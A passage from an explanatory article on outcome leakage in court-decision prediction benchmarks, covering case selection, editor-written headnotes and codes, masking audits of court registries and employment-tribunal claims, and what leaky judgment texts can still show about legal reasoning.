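Over the 35 most recent terms in the study, always predicting reversal was right for 63 percent of cases. The program had beaten the simple rules for more than a century, but it lost ground to them under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005. Its 70.2 percent accuracy is not directly comparable with the 71.4 percent reversal rate since 2007, because the first figure covers two centuries and the second less than two decades. Still, the rule a forecaster has to beat today is to always predict reversal, which can be done without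 reading the case.

### Publication and sampling

Medvedeva and McBride note that many courts publish only some of their cases and not everyone who could appeal does so. A dataset that pairs lower-court rulings with the results of appeals therefore leaves out cases in which the losing party did not appeal.

The builder then adds more filters. For their comparison of communicated cases and judgments, Medvedeva and colleagues kept only English documents and removed duplicates and cases whose facts were missing or badly formatted. The Court writes in English or French, so the language filter probably removes many cases against French-speaking states. Aletras and colleagues chose Articles 3, 6 and 8 partly because those articles had the most cases that a script could collect. A score on such a set may not hold for other articles or states, although neither choice obviously favours one outcome.

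### When selection is leakage

Whether the choice of cases leaks the outcome depends mainly on whether the cases were selected before or after the decision. The Supreme Court's agreement to hear a case is public before it rules, so a forecaster may use that fact, and a high reversal rate among accepted cases is not outcome leakage. However, a program tested only on accepted appeals may be useless for the thousands that the Court turns away, which limits what its score means.

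A lawyer reading a newly communicated case doesn't know whether it will settle, but a benchmark built from judgments includes only cases that did not. Nothing in the communicated case reveals that it didn't settle, but the score measures only how well a model predicts the outcomes of cases that go to judgment.

A filter that acts after the decision can change what the record itself implies. Let S mean that a case is in the dataset, with R for the record and Y for the decision as before. Then

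P(Y | R, S) = P(Y | R) × P(S | R, Y) ÷ P(S | R)

If the choice of cases did not depend on the decision, the last two terms cancel, and a given record has the same chance of each outcome inside the dataset as outside it. Otherwise the chances differ. In an invented example, a court hears 100 eviction cases with very similar records, orders 80 evictions and refuses 20. It publishes all 20 refusals, because they are unusual, and 20 of the evictions. The chance of a refusal is 20 percent across all 100 cases and 0.2 × 1 ÷ 0.4 = 50 percent among the published ones.

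Suppose the court does this only when the tenants have children, and publishes all its other eviction cases. The word "child" will then predict refusals in the dataset, even though families with children win no more often than other tenants. This is outcome leakage, since the word predicts the answer only because someone who knew the answers chose the cases. The earlier test of whether the text adds anything to the record would miss it, because the children were already in the record.

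Balancing the classes is also a choice made after the decision. If the builder drops violation cases at random, no word becomes a new clue, but the odds of a violation shift by the same factor for every case. In the 1,000-application example, the builder dropped two thirds of the violation cases. A case with a 90 percent chance of a violation among the court's judgments (odds of 9 to 1) has only a 75 percent chance in the balanced set (3 to 1). A program trained on that set would give a lawyer forecasts that are too pessimistic for applicants.

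Leakage is most direct when the same decision both filters the cases and determines the answer, as with the admissibility decisions that Medvedeva and colleagues labelled "no violation".

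## Headings, summaries and codes added by editors

For many published cases, an editor shortens the judge's text, gives it a title or files it under a subject, usually knowing who won. Editorial framing is the headings, headnotes, summaries, codes and other metadata that the editor adds. Ethics boards add commentary to their cases in much the same way.

Hindsight drafting, by contrast, comes from the judge. Niklaus and colleagues note, for example, that Swiss courts draft the facts together with the legal reasoning and often word them to support it. An editor who starts from such a text can pass on the judge's slant and add another. Editorial framing is usually easier to remove than the judge's, because a benchmark builder can delete a heading and keep the judgment.

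An editor's addition is harmless if someone could have written the same words before the decision. In most additions, only some of the words pass this test.

### Headnotes and syllabi

A headnote is a short summary at the top of a published judgment. The US Supreme Court calls its version a syllabus, and a Court official, the Reporter of Decisions, writes it. Each syllabus carries a notice that it is not part of the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* traces the notice to a 1906 case, *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.*, in which the federal government relied on the syllabus of an earlier decision. According to *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013), the Court rejected the government's argument because that syllabus misstated the scope of the decision. A benchmark builder who takes labels from headnotes can therefore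 record a wrong answer.

A syllabus usually describes the dispute first and then gives the ruling after the word "Held". Cutting everything from "Held" onwards removes the ruling. The remaining text includes the parties, the lower courts' rulings and the question the Court agreed to hear, all of which people knew before the decision. But the Reporter is summarising a finished opinion, so the result still influences which facts the syllabus includes.

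Subject headings can give away as much in fewer words. In the roofing dispute, an editor might file the owner's win under "contractor's delay after notice of a defect" and the roofer's win under "repair without allowing inspection". Both events happened and were in the record whoever won, but the heading shows which one the court thought decisive.

### Oyez and the "neutral" facts

Oyez, an online archive of the US Supreme Court, describes cases for general readers under the headings "facts of the case", "question" and "conclusion". In *JUSTICE*, Alsayed, Syed and colleagues (2021) used the facts to predict which side won, calling them the "absolute, neutral facts of the case written by the court clerk". *CaseFacts* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark that draws on 3,299 Oyez cases, describes all three fields as summaries that legal experts wrote from the Court's documents. This description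 is more accurate because Oyez is not part of the Court.

Some of these summaries may predate the ruling, because Oyez also covers pending cases. However, Oyez only went online in the 1990s, so anyone summarizing an older case for it could look up the result. The "question" field seems safer, because the Court takes most appeals on questions stated in advance. But an editor writing after the ruling may state the question that the Court ended up answering.

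Alsayed and colleagues trained seven simple classifiers to predict outcomes from the summaries and combined their predictions by vote. The combined prediction was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This modest score doesn't rule out leakage, because the summaries were short (189 words on average, and 13 in the shortest) and the classifiers used weighted word counts.

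The score is also hard to interpret. In the original 2,384 cases, the first party won 89 percent of the time. To balance the results, Alsayed and colleagues used a language model to make reworded copies of the 270 cases that the second party had won, replacing about half the words, until they had 1,350. Then they duplicated every case with the party names swapped and the result reversed. They appear to have separated the test cases only after these steps, so versions of the same case could end up in both training and testing. The best single classifier, at 68 percent, was one that copies the answers of the most similar training cases, which may be a sign of such overlap.

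### Expert codes

Political scientists often study the Supreme Court using the Supreme Court Database, which Harold Spaeth started in the 1980s. It records each case as a row of codes. Many of the codes give facts that were public before the decision, such as the parties, the court the case came from and what that court had decided.

The issue code, which classifies what the case is about, is less safe. In *Online Codebook*, Spaeth writes that he coded most modern cases a few days after the Court handed them down. Under the Supreme Court Database's rules, the coder takes the issue from the Court's own statements of what the case is about, which are mostly in the opinion. The issue then affects another code, because coders mark a ruling as liberal or conservative according to whether it supports or opposes the issue, as the database's *Decision Direction* page explains.

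Good Authority, a political science site, uses *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969) to illustrate the problem. The case concerned a joint operating agreement between two newspapers. A ruling for the newspapers counts as liberal if the coder files the case under freedom of speech and the press, but conservative if the coder files it under antitrust.

Harvey and Woodruff (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, examined a sample of broadly comparable cases and found that the choice of issue code depended on who had won and on the known leanings of the court that decided the case. Coders who assume that liberal courts make liberal rulings would be expected to produce this pattern. Harvey and Woodruff found that, as a result, the database overstates how much judges' preferences affect outcomes and understates the influence of Congress.

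An invented example shows how this could help a forecasting program. A liberal court hears 40 newspaper cases, and the newspapers win 20. The coder files 15 of the wins under free speech and 15 of the losses under antitrust, so all 30 rulings count as liberal. The other five wins go under antitrust and the other five losses under free speech. A program that guesses "win" for free speech and "loss" for antitrust is right in 30 of the 40 cases. The pattern would reverse under a conservative court, so the program would also need data on which judges were sitting.

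*A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* reports using only data available before the decision, but its inputs include the issue code, the set of sitting judges and the reason the Court gave for hearing the case. The Court usually states that reason only in its opinion. It is unknown how much these inputs improved the forecasts. Harvey and Woodruff measured bias in the codes, not its effect on forecasts, and many cases have only one plausible issue.

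A coder could avoid the problem by taking the issue from the petition, which a party files before the Court agrees to hear the case. The codes would still be a limited basis for testing legal reasoning. In *Coding Complexity*, Shapiro (2009) recoded a random sample of recent cases and found that the database leaves out significant information about law and doctrine.

### Registry metadata

Many courts publish their decisions in online registries with fields for the court, the type of document, the subject and sometimes the outcome. Benchmark builders like these fields because they provide labels without manual annotation. Ovcharov checked how often the answer also appeared in the text given to the model.

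The decisions came from registries in France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Nine models from six companies read at most the first 6,000 characters of each decision. Their tasks were to name the type of court (in Lithuania, the type of case), the form of the document, its subject, the laws it cites or the outcome. No registry had usable fields for all five tasks.

Ovcharov compared them with the keyword search mentioned earlier, which uses no model. The search looks for answer names in the first 1,500 characters and returns the longest one it finds, or the most common answer if it finds none. It beat the majority baseline in six tasks.

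| Accuracy (%) | Majority baseline | Keyword search | Nine models | Nine models, names masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: form of document | 50 | 96 | 99–100 | 52–100 |
| France: type of court | 33 | 84 | 99–100 | 92–100 |
| Poland: form of document | 33 | 66 | 67–74 | 57–71 |
| Czech Republic: form of document | 50 | 56 | 58–95 | 45–91 |
| Lithuania: type of case | 25 | 49 | 73–99 | 50–96 |
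| France: form of document | 21 | 45 | 54–78 | 31–74 |

The Dutch task has two possible answers, *uitspraak* (a court's ruling) and *conclusie* (an advisory opinion from the Procurator General at the Supreme Court).

None of these six tasks involves predicting who won. A French appeal court's name is known before it rules, and it gives away the answer only because the builder chose the name as the answer to predict. A document's form can be more closely related to the outcome. The Czech Constitutional Court issues a *nález* when it decides the merits and a *usnesení* for a procedural resolution, so a builder who wanted to test whether models can predict if the applicant won would also have to remove those words.

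Most of the printed answers were part of the decisions, but the Lithuanian portal had added its own in a header on every document, which gave the type of case and its subject categories. Removing the header cut the number of documents with a printed answer from 1,000 to 58 and lowered the keyword search's score on the type of case from 75 to 49 percent.

### Masking the names

A successful keyword search shows that the answer is in the text, but a model may not have used it. Ovcharov therefore masked the names of the possible answers, in all their grammatical forms, and retested the same models on the masked documents. The keyword search's score then fell to about the majority baseline or below in all six tasks.

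Nine models and six tasks make 54 pairs, and accuracy fell significantly in 39 of them. The largest drop was 48 points: Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, went from 99.8 to 52.3 percent on the Dutch task, little better than a coin toss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 barely moved. It stayed within one point of its earlier score in five tasks and lost 4.2 points on the Czech one. (Some losses by its smaller sibling, Claude Haiku 4.5, are a matter of format. Without the printed name it more often answered in a paragraph, and the scoring reads only the first line.)

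Sonnet 5's steady scores don't show that it was reasoning about law. Every Dutch *conclusie* comes from the Procurator General's office, whose name stayed in the metadata, and Ovcharov attributes the scores that stayed high on that task to this clue. The French court task also had other clues. The median model lost only 1.1 points on it when the names were removed, although the keyword search had solved 84 percent of the task.

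Leakage also hid differences between the models. All nine scored at least 99 percent on the unmasked Dutch texts, but from 52 to nearly 100 percent on the masked ones. Masking widened the gap between the best and worst models in all six tasks. It also changed the rankings. Qwen3 235B clearly led on French document forms and Mistral Large 3 on Lithuanian case types when the names were visible, but Sonnet 5 led both once they were masked, by 8.8 and 7.1 points. Someone who uses the scores only to compare models can therefore still choose the wrong one. Leakage is not the only reason the models looked alike, though, since the tasks without printed answers had no clear leader either.

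### The French outcome task

In one task in the benchmark, the model does have to pick an outcome, choosing among seven after reading the facts of a French court decision with the ruling removed. Of the 810 decisions, 93 percent come from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The keyword search matched the 32 percent baseline of always choosing the most common outcome, so this task showed no leakage of answer names. The nine models scored from 27 to 44 percent, and three fell below the baseline.

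These results don't prove that the facts are free of hindsight. The Cour de cassation reviews how the lower court applied the law and does not re-examine the facts, so the facts alone may be of little use for predicting the result. The descriptions of the facts are also short, with a median of 825 characters, which may leave little room for hints or other useful information. In 2017, Octavia-Maria Şulea and colleagues reported very high scores on about 127,000 decisions of the same court, but they used the whole case description as input, and Niklaus and colleagues suspect that it revealed the labels.

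Registry fields can also be poor labels. In the French document-form task, the registry files 165 of the 787 documents under "other", although 112 of those 165 are in substance ordinary judgments of the Cour de cassation. No model matched the registry's label on more than 2.4 percent of the 165.

Ovcharov also corrected a scoring error in an earlier release, which had marked Czech answers wrong if the model wrote them with accents, as in *usnesení*, because the answer list left accents out. The error understated accuracy by up to 90 points and put the wrong model first on the Czech task. The corrected study includes no models from OpenAI or Google, and stronger models than any of the nine have since appeared. These newer models may depend less on printed names, as Sonnet 5 did, but they may also be better at finding the remaining clues.

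### Summaries written by language models

A language model can do the editor's work on thousands of judgments. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) presents a dataset drawn from about 16,000 Indian judgments, with the stated aim of imitating a judge who has not yet heard all the arguments. Law students marked the factual passages, and LLaMA-3-70B rewrote those in the test set in plainer language. Rewriting may remove a phrase such as "failed to show", but it keeps the judge's choice of facts. Another part of the dataset uses passages sorted by a legal website's software. Some of the website's categories, such as "Accepted by Court", could only be applied after the decision.

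A model that summarises a full judgment has the result in its input, and may select the facts that explain that result even if told not to state it. Such instructions are unreliable. In the employment-tribunal test set of Watson and colleagues, the summaries for about a quarter of the claims revealed the outcome.

Stricter instructions create a different problem. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), OpenAI's o1 summarised 500 US appeal cases, changed the names, and set out each side's best arguments in one paragraph. Its instructions were to make both sides equally strong and not to hint at the ruling. That suits a test of whether models answer consistently. But if one side had a weak case, making the two sides look equal hides a weakness that the judges could see, and the court's ruling may no longer be the right answer to the question as written.

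### Would a blind summariser solve the problem?

A blind summariser writes without knowing the result. Whether this works depends on what the summariser reads. In the earlier notation, R is the record, Y the decision and T the judgment's account of the facts. Let S be the summary. A blind summariser who works only from the record cannot leak the decision:

I(S; Y | R) = 0

If the summariser instead reads the judgment's facts, with the ruling cut off, then

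I(S; Y | R) ≤ I(T; Y | R)

The summary may keep all of the judge's hints or lose some, but it cannot add new ones. The version of the roofing dispute in which the owner wins leaves out the satellite dish, so someone who summarises that version cannot restore it.

Hiding the outcome from a language model is also hard. If the decision was in its training data, the model may recognise the case from the judgment and recall who won. Changing the names in the summary helps prevent this only in models that are given the summary later.

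Even a summariser who has the full record and doesn't know the outcome may lean towards one side. The students in Holyoak and Simon's research came to see the evidence as favouring the verdict they were leaning towards, and a summariser could do the same. Suppose a summariser guesses the result correctly 70 percent of the time and slants each summary to match. A model that follows the slant will also score 70 percent. The summariser has then done the legal reasoning for the model, though this isn't outcome leakage, because the guess came from the record.

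Researchers rarely have the full record. The closest large-scale substitute is probably the Strasbourg court's communicated cases, which mostly give the applicant's side.

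## Measuring how far a model relies on leaked cues

A text can give away the outcome without affecting a model's score, because the model may not use the giveaway or may get the same answer from something else in the text. To find out how much of a score depends on leaks, researchers mark the leaking items, hide part of the input, or remove suspect phrases and see what changes.

### Marking the leaking items

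In the simplest audit, people mark the test items that reveal the answer, and the researcher compares the model's scores on marked and unmarked items. A higher score on the marked items suggests that the model uses the leaks, but those items may also be easier for other reasons. For example, if a tribunal strikes out a claim after the worker stops answering letters, the account will probably mention the striking out, but most readers could have guessed the result from the worker's silence alone.

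People who read one item at a time will miss some clues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people reason about examples individually, while programs find patterns that recur across a whole dataset. In one well-known dataset of Strasbourg cases, the paragraph number at which the statement of facts began was a strong clue to the outcome, but nobody reading a single case would find it odd that the facts started at paragraph 6 instead of paragraph 1.

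A language model can do the marking more cheaply. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) used one to grade how far web documents gave away the answers to forecasting questions. Its grades matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of 134 documents, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. A three-word phrase on its own is much harder to judge, though, because it lacks the context of a whole document.

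### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model trained from scratch and tested on only part of each item, chosen because that part should not be enough to answer. If the model scores well, the dataset contains a shortcut.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried this on ten datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their program read only the second sentence but still beat the majority baseline on six of them. On one of the crowd-written datasets already described, it scored 69 percent against a baseline of 34. On another it scored 87 percent, higher than the best published result of 81 for a program that read both sentences.

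For court cases, the equivalent test is to train a model on one section of the judgment. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) trained four kinds of model on the procedure section of Strasbourg judgments, the facts, or both. Models trained on the procedure alone performed worst. This comparison shows where the useful information is, but not whether it is leakage, because the Court published all of these sections after deciding the cases, as Steging and colleagues warn.

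A low score from a partial-input baseline does little to show that a benchmark is free of leaked cues. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code letter to each sentence in a pair. A with B meant the second sentence followed from the first, A with F meant it contradicted the first, and A with D meant it did neither. Other letters were paired in the same way, so no single letter indicated the answer. A model that saw one sentence could only guess, even though a model that saw both could answer every item correctly from the letters alone.

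They found a milder version in real data. A program that read only the second sentence was right 70.1 percent of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6 percent, so the extra word let the program solve 15 percent of the items it had been getting wrong. One of these items paired "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". In the training captions, children near a camera were usually smiling, so the program had learned that crying contradicts a camera. A similar clue could be hidden in court texts if a stock phrase accompanied wins in one type of claim and losses in another.

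The result also depends on which model the auditor uses. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question. It chose correctly 38 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. Ovcharov then dropped the items Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of eight shuffled orders. Haiku scored 20 percent on the remaining 8,128, so the set appeared clean when tested with that model. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent on the same items, also without seeing the questions. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four did clearly better than guessing.

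These exam leaks come from badly written wrong options rather than from a decision. Some of the 51.5 percent also reflects real legal knowledge, since a model that knows Ukrainian law can reject an option saying that children under 14 may make "various" everyday transactions when the code says "minor" ones. The warning still applies to court data, where many audits use simple word-counting programs. A stronger model may find leaks that these programs miss.

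### Testing a list of suspect phrases

Auditors who already suspect particular phrases can run three experiments:

- **Train on the suspect phrases alone.** A good score shows that they are enough to predict outcomes. It does not show that a program with the full text would use them.
- **Train on the full text and mask the phrases at test time.** A drop shows that the trained program depended on them. The drop can be too large, because the masked texts look unlike anything the program saw in training, or too small, because other clues cover for the missing ones.
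- **Mask the phrases before training.** The score shows how well a program can do if it never sees them. It does not show what the program uses instead.

Editing a single cue is more precise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, moves one misleading cue and leaves the actual error in place. Any change in the model's answer must then come from the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces a similar approach to Srikanth and Rudinger, who used altered examples to check whether models given the full input rely on the shortcuts that partial-input baselines reveal.

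### The employment tribunal audit

Watson and colleagues ran all three experiments on 13,253 judgments from the UK Employment Tribunal, which contained 33,158 claims. A worker can bring several claims at once, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so the researchers predicted the outcome of each claim separately.

The programs read a few words describing the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts in about 80 words. They had to answer "win", "loss" or "other". "Other" covered results such as an order for more evidence. The language model DeepSeek read the judgments and labelled 32,030 claims for training. A human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the other 1,128, which served as the test set.

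Two doctoral students specialising in employment law then read the same short inputs as the programs, predicted the outcomes and marked leaks. At least one of them saw a leak in 25.6 percent of the claims. They were told to mark a claim only if the text explicitly revealed the result, so there are probably subtler hints among the other claims.

The best program gave a weight to each of the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek sort these phrases into explicit leaks, implicit leaks and harmless phrases, without showing it the weights. DeepSeek flagged 200 of them, or 4 percent, as possible leaks.

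| Employment Tribunal, 1,128 test claims | Macro-F1 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspects | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, suspects masked at test time | 60.85 |
| Suspects masked before training | 61.62 |
| DeepSeek, shown five solved examples | 54 |
| DeepSeek, shown none | 47 |
| The two doctoral students | about 51 |

For comparison, always answering "loss" would score about 22, based on the share of losses in the whole collection. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leaks when they are present, and that useful information remains when the leaks are removed.

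### Do the programs exploit the leaks?

Models probably do rely on leaked cues, but the audit leaves the extent very uncertain. Only the test-time masking measures how much the full program depended on the suspect phrases, and it lowered the score by 1.4 points. With 1,128 claims, chance alone can move a score like this by roughly three points either way. Comparing masked and unmasked scores on the same claims is more precise, but Watson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the drop may be due to chance. Either way, a drop this small is hard to reconcile with their remark that such a model can rely "heavily" on a small set of phrases, unless other leaks made up for the masked ones.

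The score of 56 from only 200 phrases seems to be stronger evidence of leakage, but it lacks a control, such as a program trained on 200 equally common phrases that DeepSeek had judged harmless. If that program also scored in the fifties, the suspect phrases would not be unusually predictive.

Some of the suspected leaks may not be leaks. The phrase "unauthorised deduction from" was among the strongest predictors of a win, but it may only name a type of claim that often succeeds. Testing a program on the claim description without the facts would show how much of the 62 points comes from the type of claim, but the audit doesn't include this test.

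The programs beat the two students, but this is weak evidence too. The programs had learned from more than 32,000 outcomes how often each kind of claim succeeds. The students had a suggested time of a minute and a half per claim, and the guidelines mention no feedback on their answers. Every leak available to the programs was also available to the students.

The comparison of marked and unmarked claims is more convincing. All but one of the standard programs did better on the marked claims. The exception counted single words, which is consistent with leakage, because the words in "was unfairly dismissed" reveal the outcome only when read together. The suspected phrases also received large weights more often than other phrases did. For example, "claimant failed to" was weighted strongly toward a loss. Both results suggest that the programs use leaks, but neither shows how much the leaks raise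 their scores.

### How good was the list?

All three experiments depend on the list of suspect phrases. Watson and colleagues checked the list with the 30 phrases mentioned earlier, ten from each of DeepSeek's three categories. A law professor and a doctoral candidate agreed on only 73 percent of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67 percent and with the professor on only 53 percent, not much better than a coin toss.

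Rounded to whole numbers, DeepSeek and the professor disagreed on 14 phrases. DeepSeek had passed only ten phrases in the sample as harmless, so at least four of the disagreements must be over phrases that it flagged and the professor considered harmless. The other ten could also be flagged phrases, which would make most of DeepSeek's list wrong, or they could be phrases it had passed, which would mean it missed many leaks.

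Even a low rate of missed leaks would matter, because DeepSeek labelled 4,800 phrases harmless. If the professor saw a leak in one of the ten sampled from that group, the same rate across the whole group would mean about 480 missed leaks, more than twice the length of the list. A sample of ten is far too small to support that estimate or rule it out. Watson and colleagues reply that masking experiments need good coverage of the strongest cues, not a perfect list. That is fair, but this check could hardly measure coverage.

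### Does useful information survive?

After retraining without the suspected leaks, the program scored 61.62, only 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that judgments contain real predictive information besides the leaks. The same result would appear if the program had learned to use leaks that were not on the list.

An invented example shows why the score can't settle this. A northern and a southern tribunal each decide 100 claims, of which workers lose 50 and win 50. The accounts contain two telling phrases, "failed to show" and one other, in the same pattern at both tribunals:

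| Invented accounts | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Both phrases | 36 | 8 |
| Only "failed to show" | 3 | 1 |
| Only the other phrase | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 8 | 40 |

A program that answers "lost" whenever it finds either of two phrases is right 82 times out of 100. If an auditor masks one of them, "failed to show", the program can still use the other and is right 80 times out of 100, with or without retraining.

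Masking lowered the score by two points in both the north and the south, but leakage added far more in the south. In the north, the other phrase is "final written warning". The employer's letter was in the file before the hearing, so a program that read only the file could also have scored 80, and leakage added two points. In the south, the other phrase is "was not persuaded", which the judge could write only after weighing the evidence. If nothing else in the southern accounts helps, a program without leaks would score 50, and leakage added 32 points.

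Masking the other phrase as well would lower the score to 50 at both tribunals, so it would not help the auditor tell them apart. The tribunals differ in where the phrase came from, and to find that out the auditor has to look for it in the claim form or another document written before the decision.

Three-word phrases are especially prone to this problem because they overlap. "The claimant failed to show" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to show". If the list includes only the second phrase, a retrained model can still use the other two, unless the masking blanks out the words themselves.

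Ovcharov contrasts the tribunal audit with the Ukrainian exam, arguing that deleting a cue from every item leaves a test intact, but deleting the items that contain it does not. This holds only if the auditor has found all the cues. Ovcharov was more cautious in the study of court registries, treating the accuracy that remained after masking as an upper limit on what a task measures beyond looking up the answer. The 61.62 is also best read as an upper limit.

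### Redundant leaks in the Strasbourg data

Santosh and colleagues found a case of one leak replacing another in the dataset on which Chalkidis and colleagues had reported a macro-F1 of 0.82 in 2019. Of its 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", 2,608 were applications that the Court had declared inadmissible, and inadmissibility decisions have a different layout from judgments. Judgments put the procedure first, so their facts begin at about paragraph 6 on average, compared with about paragraph 2 in the "no violation" group as a whole. Inadmissibility decisions also tend to open the facts by stating who represented the applicant, which judgments state elsewhere. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68 percent of the "no violation" texts and 17 percent of the others.

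This kind of clue may also have widened the gap between judgments and communicated cases in the 2021 experiment. Santosh and colleagues measured its effect by removing the paragraph numbers. A model trained on the original texts had a macro-F1 of 81.2 out of 100, which fell to 51.2 when they removed the numbers from the test cases only. A new model trained and tested without the numbers scored 82.7.

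Taken alone, the retraining result suggests that the paragraph numbers never mattered, and the test-time result that they accounted for 30 points. The 30-point estimate is probably too high, because a text without high paragraph numbers looks like an inadmissibility decision. Removing the numbers may therefore have misled the model as well as deprived it of a clue.

The retrained model still relied at least partly on leaked cues. The word "represented" remained in the texts, and when Santosh and colleagues inserted it into the facts of violation cases, their trained models' predictions flipped to "no violation".

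They also tested redundancy more directly by training simple decision trees to predict outcomes from single words, removing the words the trees had used, and repeating the process with new trees. For predicting whether the Court had found any violation, performance held up for several rounds and then fell steeply. For predicting which articles an applicant had invoked, it barely fell, because the trees could always use other words about the same subject. Those substitutes are mostly legitimate, since a case about police violence will naturally mention police, injuries and arrests. However, the trees' scores do not distinguish legitimate substitutes from illegitimate ones.

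The paragraphs that most influence a model may be a better sign of what it has learned. An expert on the Court marked the paragraphs that pointed to a violation in 25 test cases, and Santosh and colleagues measured what share of each model's most influential paragraphs the expert had marked. The share was 30 percent for the original model, 32 percent for the model retrained without paragraph numbers, and 34 percent after further training to ignore the suspect words, the respondent state and the length of the text. Choosing paragraphs at random gave 28 percent. With one expert and 25 cases these differences are uncertain, but a model can evidently score above 80 while relying little on what a specialist considers important.

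### Masking numbers but leaving names

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers were printed in the case texts of two datasets used to test whether models can predict which provisions apply. One dataset has more than 66,000 Indian criminal cases, and the other is the LexGLUE task of naming the Convention articles that an applicant invoked. One Indian text said that the police had registered an offence under Sections 498A, 506B and 324 of the Penal Code, and two of those three sections were correct answers. The charges were in the record before the court ruled, so including them wouldn't leak the outcome in a forecasting task, but it defeats a test of whether a model can match facts to law.

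Courts cite provisions in too many formats for a script to catch them all, so Pawar and colleagues masked every number, including dates and sums of money. On the Strasbourg task, their model reached a macro-F1 of 0.763, compared with 0.747 for an older model whose developers may not have masked anything. The higher score doesn't show that the numbers were useless, because the models differ and they report no score for theirs without masking.

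One of its examples also shows that the masking may achieve little. The text of a Strasbourg case quotes an Austrian court on "the prohibition of discrimination pursuant to Article 14". Masking removes the "14" but leaves "prohibition of discrimination", which is the article's title.

### Models that an auditor cannot retrain

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial language model on text without the suspect phrases, so they can only mask the phrases at test time, edit single cues or examine the model's reasoning. Results for one model may not hold for another, as Ovcharov found when masking the court-registry texts.

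*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation of a forecast into separate claims, checks whether each was known before the cutoff date, and weights each by its influence on the forecast. In one test, on an appeal called *Hargress* in a US federal court, the model gave zero probability to an outcome that did not happen. All five claims in its explanation described the court's decision, so the forecast relied entirely on leaked knowledge. When the system blocked court records from after the cutoff, the probability rose to 15 percent, a more realistic level of uncertainty. Legal questions had the least leakage of this kind on average, because the model could base most of its forecasts on older precedents and earlier stages of the case.

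The leaked knowledge in *Hargress* came from memory, not from the wording of a test item. The method would be less useful against hindsight drafting, because a model that takes a hint from "failed to show" may explain its answer using only facts in the record.

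## Whether a text that leaks can still test legal reasoning

Some builders of judgment-based tests no longer claim that their models forecast anything. They want to know whether a model can apply the law, and for that it may not matter when the court wrote the text. Sceptics think it does matter, and their argument runs like this:

1. The court wrote the facts in light of the result.
2. A model can use the traces that this leaves in the text.
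3. So a correct answer does not show that the model applied the law.

### How strong is the sceptical argument?

Plenty of testimony supports the first premise, including Wald's. Medvedeva and McBride quote Elizabeth Tippett and colleagues, who call the facts in judgments "highly selective summaries of the original case record". The best objection is that facts and result ought to fit each other, so a good fit doesn't prove slant. Any honest account of a claim filed too late, for example, will point to the same result. But the objection doesn't apply to disputes like the one over the leaking roof, where the record supports either result. Nobody seems to have counted how many published cases are of each kind, so the premise is safe for judgments in general but uncertain for any single test item.

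One objection to the second premise is that Watson and colleagues' program performed almost as well when they retrained it without the suspected leaks. A stronger objection now is that most of the evidence comes from programs trained on thousands of labelled judgments. A general-purpose language model tested without that training can't learn that "represented" goes with "no violation" in one dataset. It has to rely on hints that any reader would understand, such as "failed to show", or on habits of judicial writing it absorbed from its original training data. GPT-5.4 barely beat the "always violation" rule on the Article 10 cases, which suggests that the answers were not easy to infer from the Court's facts. Still, the premise requires only that a model can use the traces, and a builder can't know in advance which models will.

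The third step is too strong as it stands. No correct answer proves that anyone applied the law, since law students guess too. What matters is how much likelier a correct answer is from a model that applies the law than from one that follows the traces. Suppose the first would be right on 85 percent of the items and the second on 80 percent. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model applies the law by

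0.85 ÷ 0.80 = 1.06

which is next to nothing. Even 100 items would hardly separate the two models, because chance alone moves such a score by about four points. If the traces were good for only 50 percent, the factor would be 1.7 and 100 items would be plenty.

A score on leaking texts is therefore some evidence of legal reasoning. The strength of that evidence depends on what a model could score from the traces of the outcome alone, and nobody has a good figure for that score. Researchers usually compare a model's result with the majority baseline, which is too low if the traces help at all.

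### Reasoning from facts already found

Defenders of judgment-based tests can reply that much legal work starts from settled facts, so a test of legal reasoning need not resemble forecasting. Appeal judges mostly accept what the trial court found, and law examiners supply the facts and ask for the legal result. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) examines AI attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which a draft ruling had to link the facts to the relevant rules and show why the rules' conditions were or were not met.

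This is the best reply to the sceptics, and it is right about forecasting. But the comparison with appeal judges supports it less than it seems to. An appeal judge works from both sides' briefs and from facts the lower court settled before anyone knew how the appeal would end. A model tested on the appeal judgment reads the judge's retelling of those facts, written for the decision the model has to give. The comparison with exams is closer, since an examiner usually has an answer in mind too. But an examiner can add irrelevant facts and arguments for both sides, whereas a judge has reason to cut them.

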